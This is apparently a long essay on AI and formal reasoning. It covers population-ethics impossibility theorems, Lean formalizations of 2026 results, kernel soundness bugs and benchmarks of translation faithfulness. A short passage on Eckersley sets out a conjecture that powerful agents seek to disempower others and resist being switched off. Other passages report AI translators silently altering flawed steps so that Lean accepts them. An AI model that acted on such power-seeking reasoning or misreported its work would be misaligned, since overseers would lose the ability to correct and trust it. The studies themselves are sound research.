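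Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent contains the least information that still explains the correlation between the observations. A system with limited capacity that has to predict some observations from others would therefore tend to represent it. It also contains everything that can be learned from any one of the observations, whichever one that is, so a system that can't rely on any single input would tend to track it. They say we should intuitively expect this, and it is plausible for temperature, because chunks of a gas at equilibrium all give nearly the same estimate of its temperature and are otherwise nearly independent.

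Critics doubt that agent foundations as a whole connects to real systems. One compared it to string theory because, in his view, it tries to explain agency by reasoning about extreme levels of intelligence, as string theorists reason about extreme energies. He asked for testable predictions about current systems and said the field had persistently failed to provide them. A researcher replied that most of the work, including Wentworth's and Garrabrant's, doesn't reason about idealised superintelligence. The researcher had also predicted that language models would be reasonably good at Solomonoff's kind of prediction without special training, and reported that they are. This is a real prediction, but the researcher called the connection very loose, and the result provides no evidence about natural latents.

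The new theorem could help researchers run a more direct test. They could search a dataset for stochastic latents, compute the nearby deterministic ones, and check whether networks trained on the data represent them. If the networks usually did, that would answer the critic, at least for this part of the field.

It also isn't settled whether this is the right definition. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) explains a related theory by Sam Eisenstat that starts from data compression. If the two theories identified the same concepts, that would be some evidence for both, just as the equivalence of Church's and Turing's definitions of computability was evidence for both of those.

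Moral concepts are a harder case. The translation theorem requires Ann and Ben to make the same predictions, but they could agree on everything anyone will ever observe and still disagree about whether her answer to him was wrong. We could look for a natural latent in what people say about lies, since one person's verdict often lets us guess another's. That might give us the concept of what people call wrong, but an AI could fully share that concept without accepting that any of those things are wrong.

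## Population ethics: impossibility theorems and AI attempts to write new ones

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. People who agree about what makes a single life go well may each still hold inconsistent judgments about whole populations. Several of the field's best-known results are impossibility theorems, so it is a natural place to ask an AI for new ones.

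### The mere addition paradox

Derek Parfit published the first of these results in 1984. Suppose we can measure how well a life goes for the person living it, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for that person. Compare three populations:

| | Who exists | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 100 and 1 million at 20 | 120 million | 60 |
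| B | 2 million at 65 | 130 million | 65 |

Many people would make these judgments:

- A+ is at least as good as A. The original million are no worse off, and the others have lives worth living.
- B is better than A+. It has as many people, a higher total, a higher average and no inequality.
- A is better than B, because everyone in A has a much better life than anyone in B.

But if B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then by transitivity B is better than A.

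If we give up the third judgment, the same reasoning takes us from B, where 65 is still a good life, to populations with much worse lives. We can add 2 million people at 13 to B, then bring everyone to 42.25. Each round doubles the population and multiplies welfare by 0.65. Ten rounds starting from A give about a billion people at 1.35, and by the same reasoning this population is better than A. Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the claim that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

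Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by total welfare, accepts the conclusion. Average utilitarianism avoids it, because adding the million people at 20 lowers the average from 100 to 60. But adding 100,000 people at −100 lowers it only to about 82, so the theory prefers adding people in misery to adding people with lives worth living. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion and shows that three compromise theories also have serious problems:

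- Yew-Kwang Ng multiplies average welfare by a number that grows with the population but levels off. In one of Arrhenius's examples, there is one person at 100. Adding one person at −1 gives a value of about 94, but adding two people at +1 gives only about 92.
- Theodore Sider lines up people with positive welfare from best off to worst off and gives each less weight than the one before. If the second person counts half as much as the first, lives at 12 and 7 score 15.5, and two lives at 10 score 15. The theory prefers the first pair, which has less welfare and more inequality. Sider himself doesn't endorse it, for this reason.
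- Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson subtract a fixed critical level from each person's welfare before adding up. If the level is 10, a hundred people at 5 count for −500 and one person at −100 counts for −110, so it is better to add the miserable person.

### A theorem about every ranking

Finding fault with theories one at a time can't show that no better theory exists. Turing had a similar problem when he wanted to prove something about every possible method. Arrhenius solved it by proving theorems about every possible ranking of populations, six of them in all. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives much shorter proofs. The second theorem is that no transitive ranking meets these four conditions:

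- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better.
- **Dominance Addition.** If we make everyone better off and also add people with lives worth living, the result is at least as good.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any number of people at the high level. If there are enough people at the low level, it is at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level.
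- **Quality.** Some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Let 100 be an excellent life, and let 1, 2 and 3 be lives barely worth living. The proof starts with any number of people at 100.

1. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge crowd at 1. By Dominance Addition, this is at least as good.
2. Move everyone to 2. If the crowd is big enough, this is at least as good, by Inequality Aversion.
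3. Raise everyone to 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better.

So a big enough crowd at 3 is better than the people at 100, however many of them there were. This contradicts Quality.

The theorem is harder to escape than Parfit's paradox. Someone might reject the first step of the paradox because it introduces inequality without benefiting anyone who already exists, but in the theorem everyone who already exists benefits. Inequality Aversion looks like the weakest point, since a million people fall from 101 to 2. Thomas points out that its plausibility depends partly on adjacent welfare levels being close together, differing by as little as the benefit of eating a gram of chocolate. Someone who rejects it because they think no number of small gains can outweigh a great loss has to explain at which step down from 101 a tiny loss outweighs any number of gains to people who are worse off.

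Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, so Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, used a condition they would find harder to give up. Total utilitarianism implies that a million people at welfare level 100 is worse than a million at −100 together with 300 million at 1. Arrhenius wanted a theorem showing that we cannot avoid conclusions like this one, even when each group is added to an existing population.

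Thomas found a mistake in the proof, at a step that Lean would have rejected. Arrhenius needed a single background population that works however many people suffer and however badly, but in the repaired proof the background population may depend on how many suffer and how badly. Thomas thinks the weaker conclusion is not much less repugnant, but admits that the difference is hard to understand.

### Which condition should go?

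If "better than" is transitive, at least one of the four conditions is false, but like any impossibility theorem, this one doesn't show which. If Ben is certain of transitivity and his credences obey the probability axioms, he must give at least one of the conditions a credence of 3/4 or less, by the same reasoning as in Suppes's theorem.

Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) gives up Quality and counts the intuition against the repugnant conclusion among the best candidates for revision. The philosopher Knutsson denies that population ethics is exceptionally difficult and objects to the assumption that some people's happiness can counterbalance other people's suffering. Four of Arrhenius's six theorems have such a condition, which lets large enough gains to happy people make up for lowering someone else's welfare below zero. But the proof of the second theorem uses only lives worth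 living, so Knutsson's objection doesn't affect it.

### The paradox in Isabelle/HOL

Larry Temkin suggested giving up transitivity instead. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, used Isabelle/HOL to find out how far transitivity must be weakened.

They rank possible worlds and treat "A" as the proposition that population A exists, which may be true at several worlds. To compare A with B, they look at the best worlds among those where A or B exists. A is at least as good as B if A exists at at least one of these worlds, and better if, in addition, B exists at none of them. Whether comparisons between populations are transitive therefore depends on the ranking of worlds and on what "best" means.

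"Best" has two usual definitions. A world is optimal if it is at least as good as every other candidate, and maximal if no candidate is better than it. The definitions differ when some worlds can't be compared. In Thornley's example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, both options are maximal and neither is optimal. Parent and Benzmüller also tried a rule from David Lewis that works even when worlds keep getting better without end.

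They entered the three judgments in the paradox as premises. Nitpick looked for models, and a tool called Sledgehammer asked automatic provers for contradictions. The table shows when the judgments are consistent:

| Ranking of worlds | Optimal | Maximal | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | yes | yes | yes |
| No cycles of "better than" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Better than" is transitive | yes | only with infinitely many worlds | yes |
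| Interval order | no | no | no |
| "At least as good as" is transitive | no | only with infinitely many worlds | no |
| The same, and all worlds comparable | no | no | no |

An interval order gives each world a range of value, and one world is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. This allows for differences too small to notice, but it doesn't resolve the paradox.

If we only rule out cycles, three worlds are enough for a model. A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ and A are equally good, so no series of improvements leads back to its starting point. Parent and Benzmüller present ruling out only cycles as less extreme than dropping transitivity altogether. However, an agent with this ranking is open to the same kind of money pump as Ann was with ice cream, going from A to A+ to B and back to A.

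The result for a transitive "better than" and optimal worlds also needs care. The premises are formally consistent, but they can be satisfied without B being better than A+ in the sense people mean. Consider a model with one A-world, one A+ world and two B-worlds. The A-world is better than both B-worlds and exactly as good as the A+ world. The A+ world is exactly as good as the first B-world but can't be compared with the second. The two B-worlds are equally good. Among the A+ world and the two B-worlds, only the first B-world is at least as good as the other two, so the definition makes B better than A+, even though neither B-world is better than the A+ world.

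For maximal worlds, Sledgehammer proved the contradiction when there were up to seven worlds and then ran out of time. Parent and Benzmüller proved by hand that any model must contain an endless series of better and better B-worlds. They doubt that this is a good way to avoid the paradox, because every obligation holds trivially when there is no best world. Their table shows that a transitive "better than" does not avoid the paradox for maximal worlds if there are only finitely many, although they say in their summary that it does so whichever rule we choose.

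### Should an AI be uncertain about what is good?

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that these theorems are a practical problem for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people, such as how to allocate doctors' time. A system with a complete ranking of outcomes must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, and Eckersley considers it irresponsible to choose which condition it violates while people disagree so much. Learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because people who compare two populations at a time give the same conflicting answers. He recommends that such systems have uncertain objectives.

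One way to do this is to leave gaps in the ranking. Eckersley proves that a cycle like Parfit's needs at least two gaps, because if there were only one, transitivity would fill it. To see how two gaps can be enough, suppose we aren't sure what the critical level should be. We count each life as its welfare minus c, and rank one population above another only if it does better for every c from 0 to 40. In millions, the values are:

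- A: 100 − c
- A+: 120 − 2c
- B: 130 − 2c

B always beats A+ by 10. But A+ beats A only if c is below 20, and B beats A only if c is below 30, so A can't be compared with either. Eckersley mentions a theory by John Broome, which has a vague neutral level, as a plausible view of this general kind.

This doesn't refute Arrhenius, who allows for gaps in the ranking. If we can't compare A+ with A, then A+ isn't at least as good as A, and the first judgment fails. Thomas notes that the second theorem still holds even if Dominance Addition requires only that the new population not be worse. To avoid the theorem by leaving gaps, we also have to weaken Quality to the claim that the excellent lives are not worse than the huge crowd, though most people who find the repugnant conclusion repugnant believe something stronger.

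A system with gaps in its ranking still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, but admits that none of these is ideal. If it treats a gap as permission to go ahead, it can move from A to A+, and then to B, which is better than A+. After ten rounds it reaches a billion people at 1.35. Thornley's policy of never choosing something worse than an option already turned down wouldn't stop it. Each evened-out population beats every earlier one when c is 0, so none is worse than an earlier one for every c.

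Eckersley's other proposal is to give the system probabilities for different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition in the cycle, so with n conditions, the system must give at least one of them a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. For Parfit's paradox this is 1/3. Suppose the system gives equal probability to these three rankings:

1. A, then B, then A+
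2. B, then A+, then A
3. A+, then A, then B

Each of the three original judgments now has a probability of 2/3. If we offer the system two populations at a time and it picks the one that is more likely to be better, it will swap A for A+, A+ for B, B for A, and so on forever. Eckersley would let it ask a person for help when the probabilities are close. This would stop the cycle if the system needed a margin of more than 1/3 to choose on its own, but that person may well hold the same three judgments.

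He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will do so only if others threaten a wide range of goals. The exception for uncertain agents is broad, because someone who can switch off a system threatens almost any goal it might have. An agent that is unsure which of several goals is right may also notice that more resources would help with all of them.

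### Voting theory in Lean

The three rankings above also produce a voting paradox. If each of three voters holds a different one of these rankings, majorities prefer A+ to A, B to A+, and A to B. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings meets a few conditions that seem reasonable.

Experts have made mistakes in this field too. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (Holliday, Norman and Pacuit, 2021) lists three published claims that counterexamples refuted, including Arrow's original statement of his own theorem. Other researchers had already checked proofs of Arrow's theorem with proof assistants. Holliday and colleagues wanted to check the properties of particular voting methods, starting with Split Cycle. This method counts a majority win only if its margin is larger than the smallest margin in every cycle that contains both candidates. In the example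 all three margins are equal, so none of the wins counts and the candidates tie.

While writing the proofs in Lean, Holliday and colleagues found that a draft paper on Split Cycle had left out some assumptions, such as that certain sets aren't empty, and they corrected it. The draft also required each voter to rank all the candidates in order, but none of the proofs they formalized needed an assumption this strong. Most needed only that no voter strictly prefers x to y and also y to x. The exception was the result that a candidate can't win if every voter ranks some other candidate higher, which needs each voter's preferences to be free of cycles. So nearly all of these results also apply to voters with preferential gaps, which wasn't clear from the original proofs.

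### Three proofs by Claude

A blogger who hoped that AI could find new impossibility theorems in ethics tried the idea in three sessions with Claude. Each session had different guidance about what kind of result to look for. The blogger gave the proofs only a quick check and wasn't impressed:

| Claude's claim | The blogger's verdict |
|---|---|
| Being uncertain which moral theory is right doesn't let us escape Arrhenius's theorem. | Somewhat interesting, but intuitively obvious |
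| If a theory cares about total welfare and also about the worst complaints of individuals, it either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale. | Uninteresting, because the definition of minimising complaints does all the work |
| No AI agent can satisfy five reasonable conditions for being aligned. | Uninteresting, because it is a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970 |

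Sen's theorem shows that respecting individual freedom can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. Suppose there is one copy of a novel. Ann would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than let Ben read it. Ben would most like Ann to read it and least like it to go unread. If we respect each person's choice about their own reading, it is better for nobody to read it than for Ann to, and better for Ben to read it than for nobody to. But both prefer Ann reading it to Ben reading it, so the three judgments form a cycle. An AI can't satisfy Sen's conditions if no society can.

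A commenter who had used language models for formal philosophy examined the first proof and found that it introduced a condition called Agreement but never used it. In the text, Claude nearly admitted this, then argued that Agreement ruled out a way to avoid the impossibility, and finally conceded that the impossibility holds without it. The commenter also thought the main point was fairly obvious, because Arrhenius's theorem applies to any ranking of the right kind, including one reached by weighing several moral theories. Another axiom was meant to be stated formally but included an "e.g.", so it wasn't clear what it required.

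Uncertainty about what will happen is a more promising subject than uncertainty about moral theories. *Population Ethics under Risk* points out that the traditional conditions compare only populations that are certain to exist, not gambles between them. Proving an impossibility theorem about gambles therefore requires proposing and defending new conditions.

This is the hard part even when no gambles are involved. What makes Arrhenius's three-step theorem valuable is that each condition is difficult to reject and none is redundant. We can show the latter by finding a theory that violates only that condition:

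- Total utilitarianism violates only Quality.
- Average utilitarianism violates only Dominance Addition.
- A theory that looks only at the best-off person violates only Inequality Aversion.
- A theory on which all populations are equally good violates only Egalitarian Dominance.

Claude's Agreement condition would have failed this test. A computer can do part of the checking. If a proof doesn't use a condition, the proof still passes when we delete that condition, and a program like Nitpick can look for a model in which all but one of the conditions hold. If somebody built a library of known theorems, a program could also search it for one that already covers the new result. But people would still have to judge whether the conditions are attractive enough for their conflict to matter.

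Claude did point out, without being asked, that its second proof depended on a definition and that its third was a special case of a known result. The blogger therefore suggested having many copies of a model write dozens of proofs and another copy discard the trivial ones. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of a newer model. The AI systems that proved Lorell's conjecture and improved its constant can handle much harder mathematics, but Wentworth and Lorell had already specified what to prove. The commenter had found language models surprisingly bad even at the mathematical parts of formal philosophy, such as finding counterexamples, and suggested that this might be because their training data contains a lot of bad philosophical reasoning but not much bad mathematics.

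## When the formal proof and the written proof differ: Navier-Stokes

Translating ordinary language into formal language should be easier in mathematics than in philosophy, because mathematicians agree on what their terms mean. AI systems did a great deal of this translation in 2026. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that this use of AI, called autoformalization, became practical this year. On 4 September Anthropic announced that its AI had written a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

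Four days later, OpenAI announced a theorem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts from rest and breaks down in this way, although its kinetic energy stays bounded. An outside force drives the flow, as the official problem statement allows. According to The Next Web, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours.

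Weinberg (2026) reports in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, on a blog for philosophers, that the company released 722 more manuscripts in October, with 337 results on open problems. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People now even use Lean to claim a theorem before explaining it, which Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, compares to using a time-stamp.

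OpenAI published the Navier-Stokes proof both as a paper and as Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the code does not guarantee that the paper's proof is correct.

### Two kinds of translation

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks. In the first, the theorem's statement is already correctly written in Lean, and an AI has to turn a written proof into a Lean proof. It succeeds if Lean accepts a proof of that statement with no gaps and no extra axioms. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text so that every definition, lemma and step keeps its meaning. Success at the first task shows that the theorem is true, but we need the second to learn from Lean whether the written argument is right.

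One of their examples is the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a proof that wrongly factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. So the theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but the written proof is still wrong.

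The formal proof can differ from the written one because the AI revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process compares the two proofs. If the written proof contains a real error, the AI can finish only by departing from it.

### Four derivatives or five

One mismatch between the written and formal Navier-Stokes proofs is simple enough to work through. It concerns functions on a torus, which we can picture as a square whose opposite edges are joined. Let N be the operation that takes a function's rate of change in one fixed direction. If F has average zero, N⁻¹F is the function with average zero whose rate of change in that direction is F. A lemma in OpenAI's paper limits the size of the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m, using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

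The paper's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). The larger |k| is, the faster the wave oscillates.
2. If we have a bound on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, wave k has a size of at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4).
3. Undoing N divides each wave by a number that may be small, but this costs at most one factor of (1 + |k|). Taking m derivatives costs m more factors.
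4. So wave k contributes at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³. The number of pairs at a distance of about r from the origin is proportional to r, so together they contribute about r × r⁻³ = r⁻². Adding this up over all distances gives a finite total.

With a fifth derivative, the contributions shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, and their sum is finite again. A bound that needs five derivatives is weaker than one that needs four, so the Lean theorem doesn't establish the paper's lemma. But the argument for four looks correct, and the rest of the Lean proof evidently works with the weaker bound.

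Their other main example is an estimate involving pressure, which OpenAI's paper and the Lean code state differently and prove by different methods. The paper's proof relies on a published theorem about certain operators, but the Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem. If the paper had misapplied the theorem, checking the Lean proof would not have revealed the mistake.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. The dispute is about whether the formal proof matches the written one. They conclude, reasonably, that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. But "mistranslation" may be too strong a word, because OpenAI described the code as formalizations of the papers' results and didn't promise in that description to follow each step of the written proofs.

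Someone who only wants to know whether fluids can behave this way can ignore the mismatch. A reader of Gewirth can't, because the question is usually whether his argument works, and a valid proof of his conclusion from other premises would be a different contribution.

### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation can be extremely hard. A textbook could list every polynomial with whole-number coefficients in ten variables, n and x₁, …, x₉. For one polynomial p from the list, it could define c as the smallest n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, set r = 1/(c + 1), and include the identity (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is school algebra, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then c and r don't exist.

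No program can determine, for every polynomial on the list, whether r exists. For any given n, a search will find a solution if there is one, but otherwise it runs forever. Even if we had a device that could always determine whether a search would end, we would have to use it on infinitely many values of n before concluding that every n has a solution. The problem is therefore harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Bastounis and colleagues make the problem as hard as they like by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of c.

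Lean's acceptance doesn't help here. In a smaller example, p is x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, p is zero when x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so c doesn't exist. But the function in Lean's library that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes c = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The theorem applies to a translator that must always give an answer and must never be wrong. No human translator meets that standard either, so we can conclude less about AI from the theorem than it may seem. A translator that doesn't always have to give a definite answer could say that it doesn't know, or could write "if there is such a smallest n, then…".

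Whether that second option is faithful depends on a dispute between Bertrand Russell and P. F. Strawson. Russell held that "the present king of France is bald" is false, because part of its meaning is that France has a king. Strawson replied that the sentence presupposes a king and is neither true nor false if there isn't one. Bastounis and colleagues assume something like Strawson's view when they say that a translator should refuse if r doesn't exist. On Russell's view, we can translate the sentence without knowing whether France has a king.

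### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, recommends asking four questions when someone says that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

The first can go wrong even for Fermat's Last Theorem, Miranda's example of a statement that fits on one line. Buzzard gives a version in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An attempt to prove it would fail and reveal the mistake, but a misstatement that happens to be true could be proved without revealing the mistake.

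Other statements are far longer. In November the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. To understand the statement, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional items on the list. He thinks the system's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. That is decent evidence for a famous theorem, because most errors in the list would have made the statement false. It would be much weaker evidence for a new claim not already known to be true.

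About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but in around 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered more than that. Three manuscripts without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

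Answering the second question can require a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website applied all four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and eight theorems now relied on an axiom that the site hadn't listed. The first question revealed the most problems, because thirteen of the site's English statements claimed more than the files proved.

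### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The fourth question became urgent in July 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture says that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, we always reach 1.

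The proof exploited a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, which Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). For certain complicated definitions, the kernel dropped unused parameters without checking them, and the proof hid an ill-formed expression there. The independent checker nanoda did check those parameters, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs to get past a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving a report on 28 July, and de Moura published his account on 1 August.

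In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), one of the creators of Isabelle, was sceptical of second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an unsound proof that the main kernel had accepted, and he compared using one to towing a spare car that breaks down as well. De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers him. An AI specialised in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. However, people had gone looking for these bugs, and nobody had yet relied on a false theorem because of them.

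By October Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of them, con-leche, has a proof of its own soundness. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if that set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking method can't accept a contradiction. Compiler bugs could still cause errors, and the official kernel checked the soundness proof, so trust in con-leche depends partly on the official kernel.

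People used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. With this many checkers, a false theorem is now much more likely to come from a bad translation than from a bug in the kernel.

### Measuring faithfulness

In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Hales lists this among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues report that members of the Lean community were less impressed. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but a reader who went through those statements couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked faithfulness mainly by asking other AIs.

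A common way to check a formalization is to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) combine this back-translation with direct comparison in a system called Theo. Theo first deletes the comments in the code, because an AI-written comment may describe the intended statement rather than the one in the code. It then runs two checks that use back-translation and two that compare the Lean code with the original directly, with a different AI model for each check in a pair. A further judge then decides whether each reported discrepancy is real.

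Theo also tests new definitions by trying to prove familiar facts about them. For example, a definition of "prime number" that made it impossible to prove that 7 is prime would be faulty. With this system, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, and human experts confirmed the translations. Theo also found a gap in one paper's published proof, which was possible only because it was trying to follow the argument as written.

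Bastounis and colleagues object that translating back raises the same problem, since someone has to check that translation too. This is true, but the method can still catch errors. An error goes unnoticed only if the second translation undoes it or the comparison misses it. This is less likely if different models do each step, though models with similar training may make similar mistakes.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a translator silently repairs bad steps, as GPT-6 Astra did with the polynomial. It starts with correct steps of reasoning and alters each one so that it no longer follows. An AI translates both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tries to prove or refute each translation. If the prover can prove the altered step, the translator has probably corrected it. In one case, a changed number made a step about the equation 3ˣ = 5 invalid.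 A system called Kimina then declared x to be a natural number instead of a real number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the step became trivially true.

Cornish and colleagues ran the benchmark, which has 12,784 steps with altered counterparts, on eight systems. All four systems trained specifically for translation often repaired bad steps, and those that handled correct steps best made repairs most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, repaired bad steps much less often. The test can miss unfaithful translations, since a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

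*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) compares two statements by what they imply and what implies them. Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem implies that 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³, but the real theorem doesn't. On a set of 2,183 statement pairs, the method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. AI judges caught 63.3% of the unfaithful translations, and checking only that Lean could read the statement caught 41.2%. Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge that the method misses differences that don't affect what one can prove.

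AI judges do worse when they have to say exactly what is wrong. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) had experts link each phrase of 460 mathematical statements to the matching part of a Lean version and mark the unfaithful links. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, found every defect in 34.3% of the defective statement-Lean pairs, but in only 4.5% of the pairs with two or more defects. Its F1 score for defects, which penalizes both missed defects and false alarms, was 47.8%.

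People make these mistakes too. A reference translation in an older benchmark covered only complex vector spaces, though the textbook's theorem also covered real ones. The textbook had explained many pages earlier that F stood for either the real or the complex numbers. In a second test, Feng and colleagues removed such explanations from 146 items, which made it impossible to tell whether the translation was faithful in 85 of them. The best model recognised this in only 24 of the 85, and models often gave a definite verdict anyway.

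### Why philosophy is harder

Weinberg thinks AI will probably be able to answer some philosophical questions, such as whether an argument is valid, what a belief implies, or whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgment. These are questions about what follows from what, so they suit a proof assistant. But someone first has to translate the argument, belief or principle into a formal language.

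In the vector space example, a careful reader can look up what F means on an earlier page, but has nowhere to look up what Gödel meant by "positive", or whether the person who told Ann that lying is wrong was allowing for exceptions. These cases resemble the 85 items with missing explanations, except that nobody wrote the explanations down. The right verdict on a translation will often be that we can't tell whether it is accurate, and this is the verdict current models are worst at giving.

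Comparing consequences has the same difficulty. People disagree about whether "lying is wrong" rules out lying to the murderer, so there is no agreed list of consequences to compare a translation with. The method could still be useful to an author. If an AI listed surprising consequences of a formal version of the author's view, the author could say which to keep.

It is also harder in philosophy to say what counts as a silent repair, because philosophers often leave out premises that a charitable reader supplies. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller listed the premises they added to Gewirth's argument, so an egoist can see which one to reject. A translator that added the same premises without saying so would hide the most disputed part of the argument.

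Part of the *FaithformBench* method should carry over to philosophical arguments, because it can test logical form without deciding what the words mean. Suppose we change Ann's case to "Lying is wrong, Ann's answer was wrong, therefore Ann's answer was a lie." This argument is invalid whatever "wrong" means, since an answer can be wrong for other reasons. If a translator turned it into a valid argument, we would know that the translator had added something, perhaps the premise that only lies are wrong.

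A test like this still wouldn't show whether W(x) expresses what people mean by "wrong". A program could check Claude's Lean translation of Gödel's argument only because the Isabelle/HOL original was already formal. That check couldn't show whether either version matched what Gödel meant.

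## Pensatura: an AI system that argues in prose and checks some steps in Lean

Many philosophical premises are hard to translate exactly into a formal language, so an AI that does philosophy will probably have to do most of it in ordinary language. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, a system that works this way and uses Lean for the arguments it can formalize. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a working prototype. In 2021 and 2023, the two urged philosophers to help develop AI assistants for their field. They thought systems that could do the core work themselves were further off, and Clay now says they were too cautious.

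### How it records an argument

Given a question, Pensatura runs many AI tasks that look up sources, develop arguments, examine objections and put together an answer. It keeps the results in a record so that later inquiries can use, challenge or extend them. Each argument in the record has premises, a conclusion, and an explicit claim about how the premises together support the conclusion. This claim can have its own grounds and objections.

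The support claim gets a separate entry because someone can reject it while accepting every premise, and a list of premises would have no place for that objection. Suppose Ben argues that lying is usually wrong and that Ann lied, so her lie was probably wrong. Someone who knows that Ann lied to save a life can accept both premises and still reject the inference.

The record also keeps rival readings of a source and separates what an author argued from later improvements. That would be useful for an argument like Gewirth's, to which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises to make it valid.

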